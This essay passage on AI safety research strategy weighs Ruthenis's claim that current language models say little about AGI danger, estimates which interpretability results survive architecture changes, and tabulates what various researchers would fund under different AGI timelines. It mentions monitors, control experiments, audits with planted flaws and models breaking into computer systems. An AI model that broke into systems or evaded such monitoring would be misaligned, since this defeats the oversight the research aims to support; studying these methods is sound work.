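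This work could be useful even if Byrnes is wrong about language models, because developers of today's systems also have to choose what to reward in training. If he is right, interpretability would still be necessary, because the system would learn its model of the world from experience and its designers would have to find out what it had learned.

Ruthenis (2023) argues in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* that the classic fears about AI concern systems that can plan secretly and pursue goals as people do. If language models show no sign of this, he writes, they are safe because they aren't that kind of system, and we learn about as much about AGI from studying them as we would learn about winning a philosophical debate with a human from studying gorillas. He also argues that the same limit keeps them safe and prevents them from making outstanding scientific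 discoveries on their own, so removing it would also remove the safety. His worst case is a developer who has good evidence that language models are safe, makes what looks like a small change to the design, and doesn't realise that the evidence no longer applies.

Critics replied that researchers could learn a lot from current models, for instance by training them to misbehave. Ruthenis conceded that his title might not have been accurate, but stood by his main point. In *A Bear Case* (2025), he still expected that no known way of improving AI would lead to AGI.

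Ruthenis's argument now supports the opposite conclusion. In 2026, models solved famous open problems and broke into computer systems. He could answer that they have not yet invented new fields, or that long reasoning and reinforcement learning were the change he warned about. But if capability and danger share one limit, models that have far exceeded the expected limit on capability are also much better evidence about the danger. His warning about small changes is still sound, and it implies that developers should repeat their audits whenever they change how a model learns or reasons.

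How much of today's research would survive a new design depends on what kind of result it is. The following table is an estimate.

| Result | Another deep network | A system that is not a deep network |
|---|---|---|
| A map of one model's features or circuits | Mostly lost, so researchers would have to make a new one | Lost |
| Probes and steering patterns | The method survives, but researchers must fit it again | Useful only if the system also stores concepts as patterns of activity |
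| Methods for analysing written reasoning | Useful only if the network reasons in words | The same |
| General findings about how networks store concepts | Some would probably survive | Doubtful |
| Blind audits with planted flaws, and control experiments | Survive | Survive, if researchers can alter the system |

Induction heads are evidence for the middle column, since researchers found them in one architecture and used the idea in another. Cammarata's way of studying neurons has worked on image networks and language models, so much of it should carry over to LeCun's world models. Methods that rely on a model's written reasoning are less likely to carry over. One such method tests whether a sentence mattered by generating 100 continuations from just before it and 100 from just after it, then comparing how often each set reaches the right answer. Google DeepMind expects developers to move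 eventually to models that reason in lists of numbers, which would leave no sentences to study.

Nobody seems likely to produce AGI soon from hand-written logic, which would need far less interpretability because its designers would have written its rules. Google DeepMind argues that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models, and that studying the best existing models is a reasonable strategy even if the design changes later. It admits that much interpretability research doesn't carry over well to new designs, and suggests that people who expect a big change should focus on topics that have stayed relevant across several designs.

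### What each position would fund

Few of these people have published a budget, so parts of this comparison extend their arguments to cases they did not discuss.

| Position | If AGI may arrive within three years | If AGI is 15 or more years away |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Cheap monitors, investigations of incidents and tests on the best current models | Much the same, with more room for new methods |
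| Gao | Complete explanations of small models, with AI doing as much of the work as possible | The same research, moving gradually to larger models |
| Ngo | Some fundamental research on intelligence, despite the deadline | Much more of it |
| Potts | Adversarial testing first, supported by interpretability | Deep theory and tools for when behavioural tests fail |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Representation engineering and other safety work | The same, with money for circuits only if results improve |
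| Park | Simple limits on what AI can do | Some detailed interpretability, through patient trial and error |
| Segerie | Adversarial testing, readable reasoning and efforts to slow AI down | Regulation and a safety culture, with AGI postponed for decades |
| Byrnes | Safe drives for brain-like AGI, since he doubts that language models will get there | The same, before anyone discovers the learning algorithm |

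Under a three-year deadline, Google DeepMind, Potts and Segerie would all spend much of their money on difficult tests of real models and cheap ways to catch bad behaviour. They differ mainly over how often researchers will need to look inside the models. Gao, Ngo and Byrnes disagree with them more, because the research these three value may take longer than three years.

A funder has to choose projects without knowing when AGI will arrive. Funding only quick projects would mean the slow research starts late if AGI turns out to be 15 years away, while funding only slow research could leave the funder with nothing to use if AGI arrives in 2029. The slow research is often cheaper, since Gao's models are small and Byrnes's work is largely theoretical. A funder who expects AGI soon could therefore give most of its money to practical tools and still keep several long projects going.
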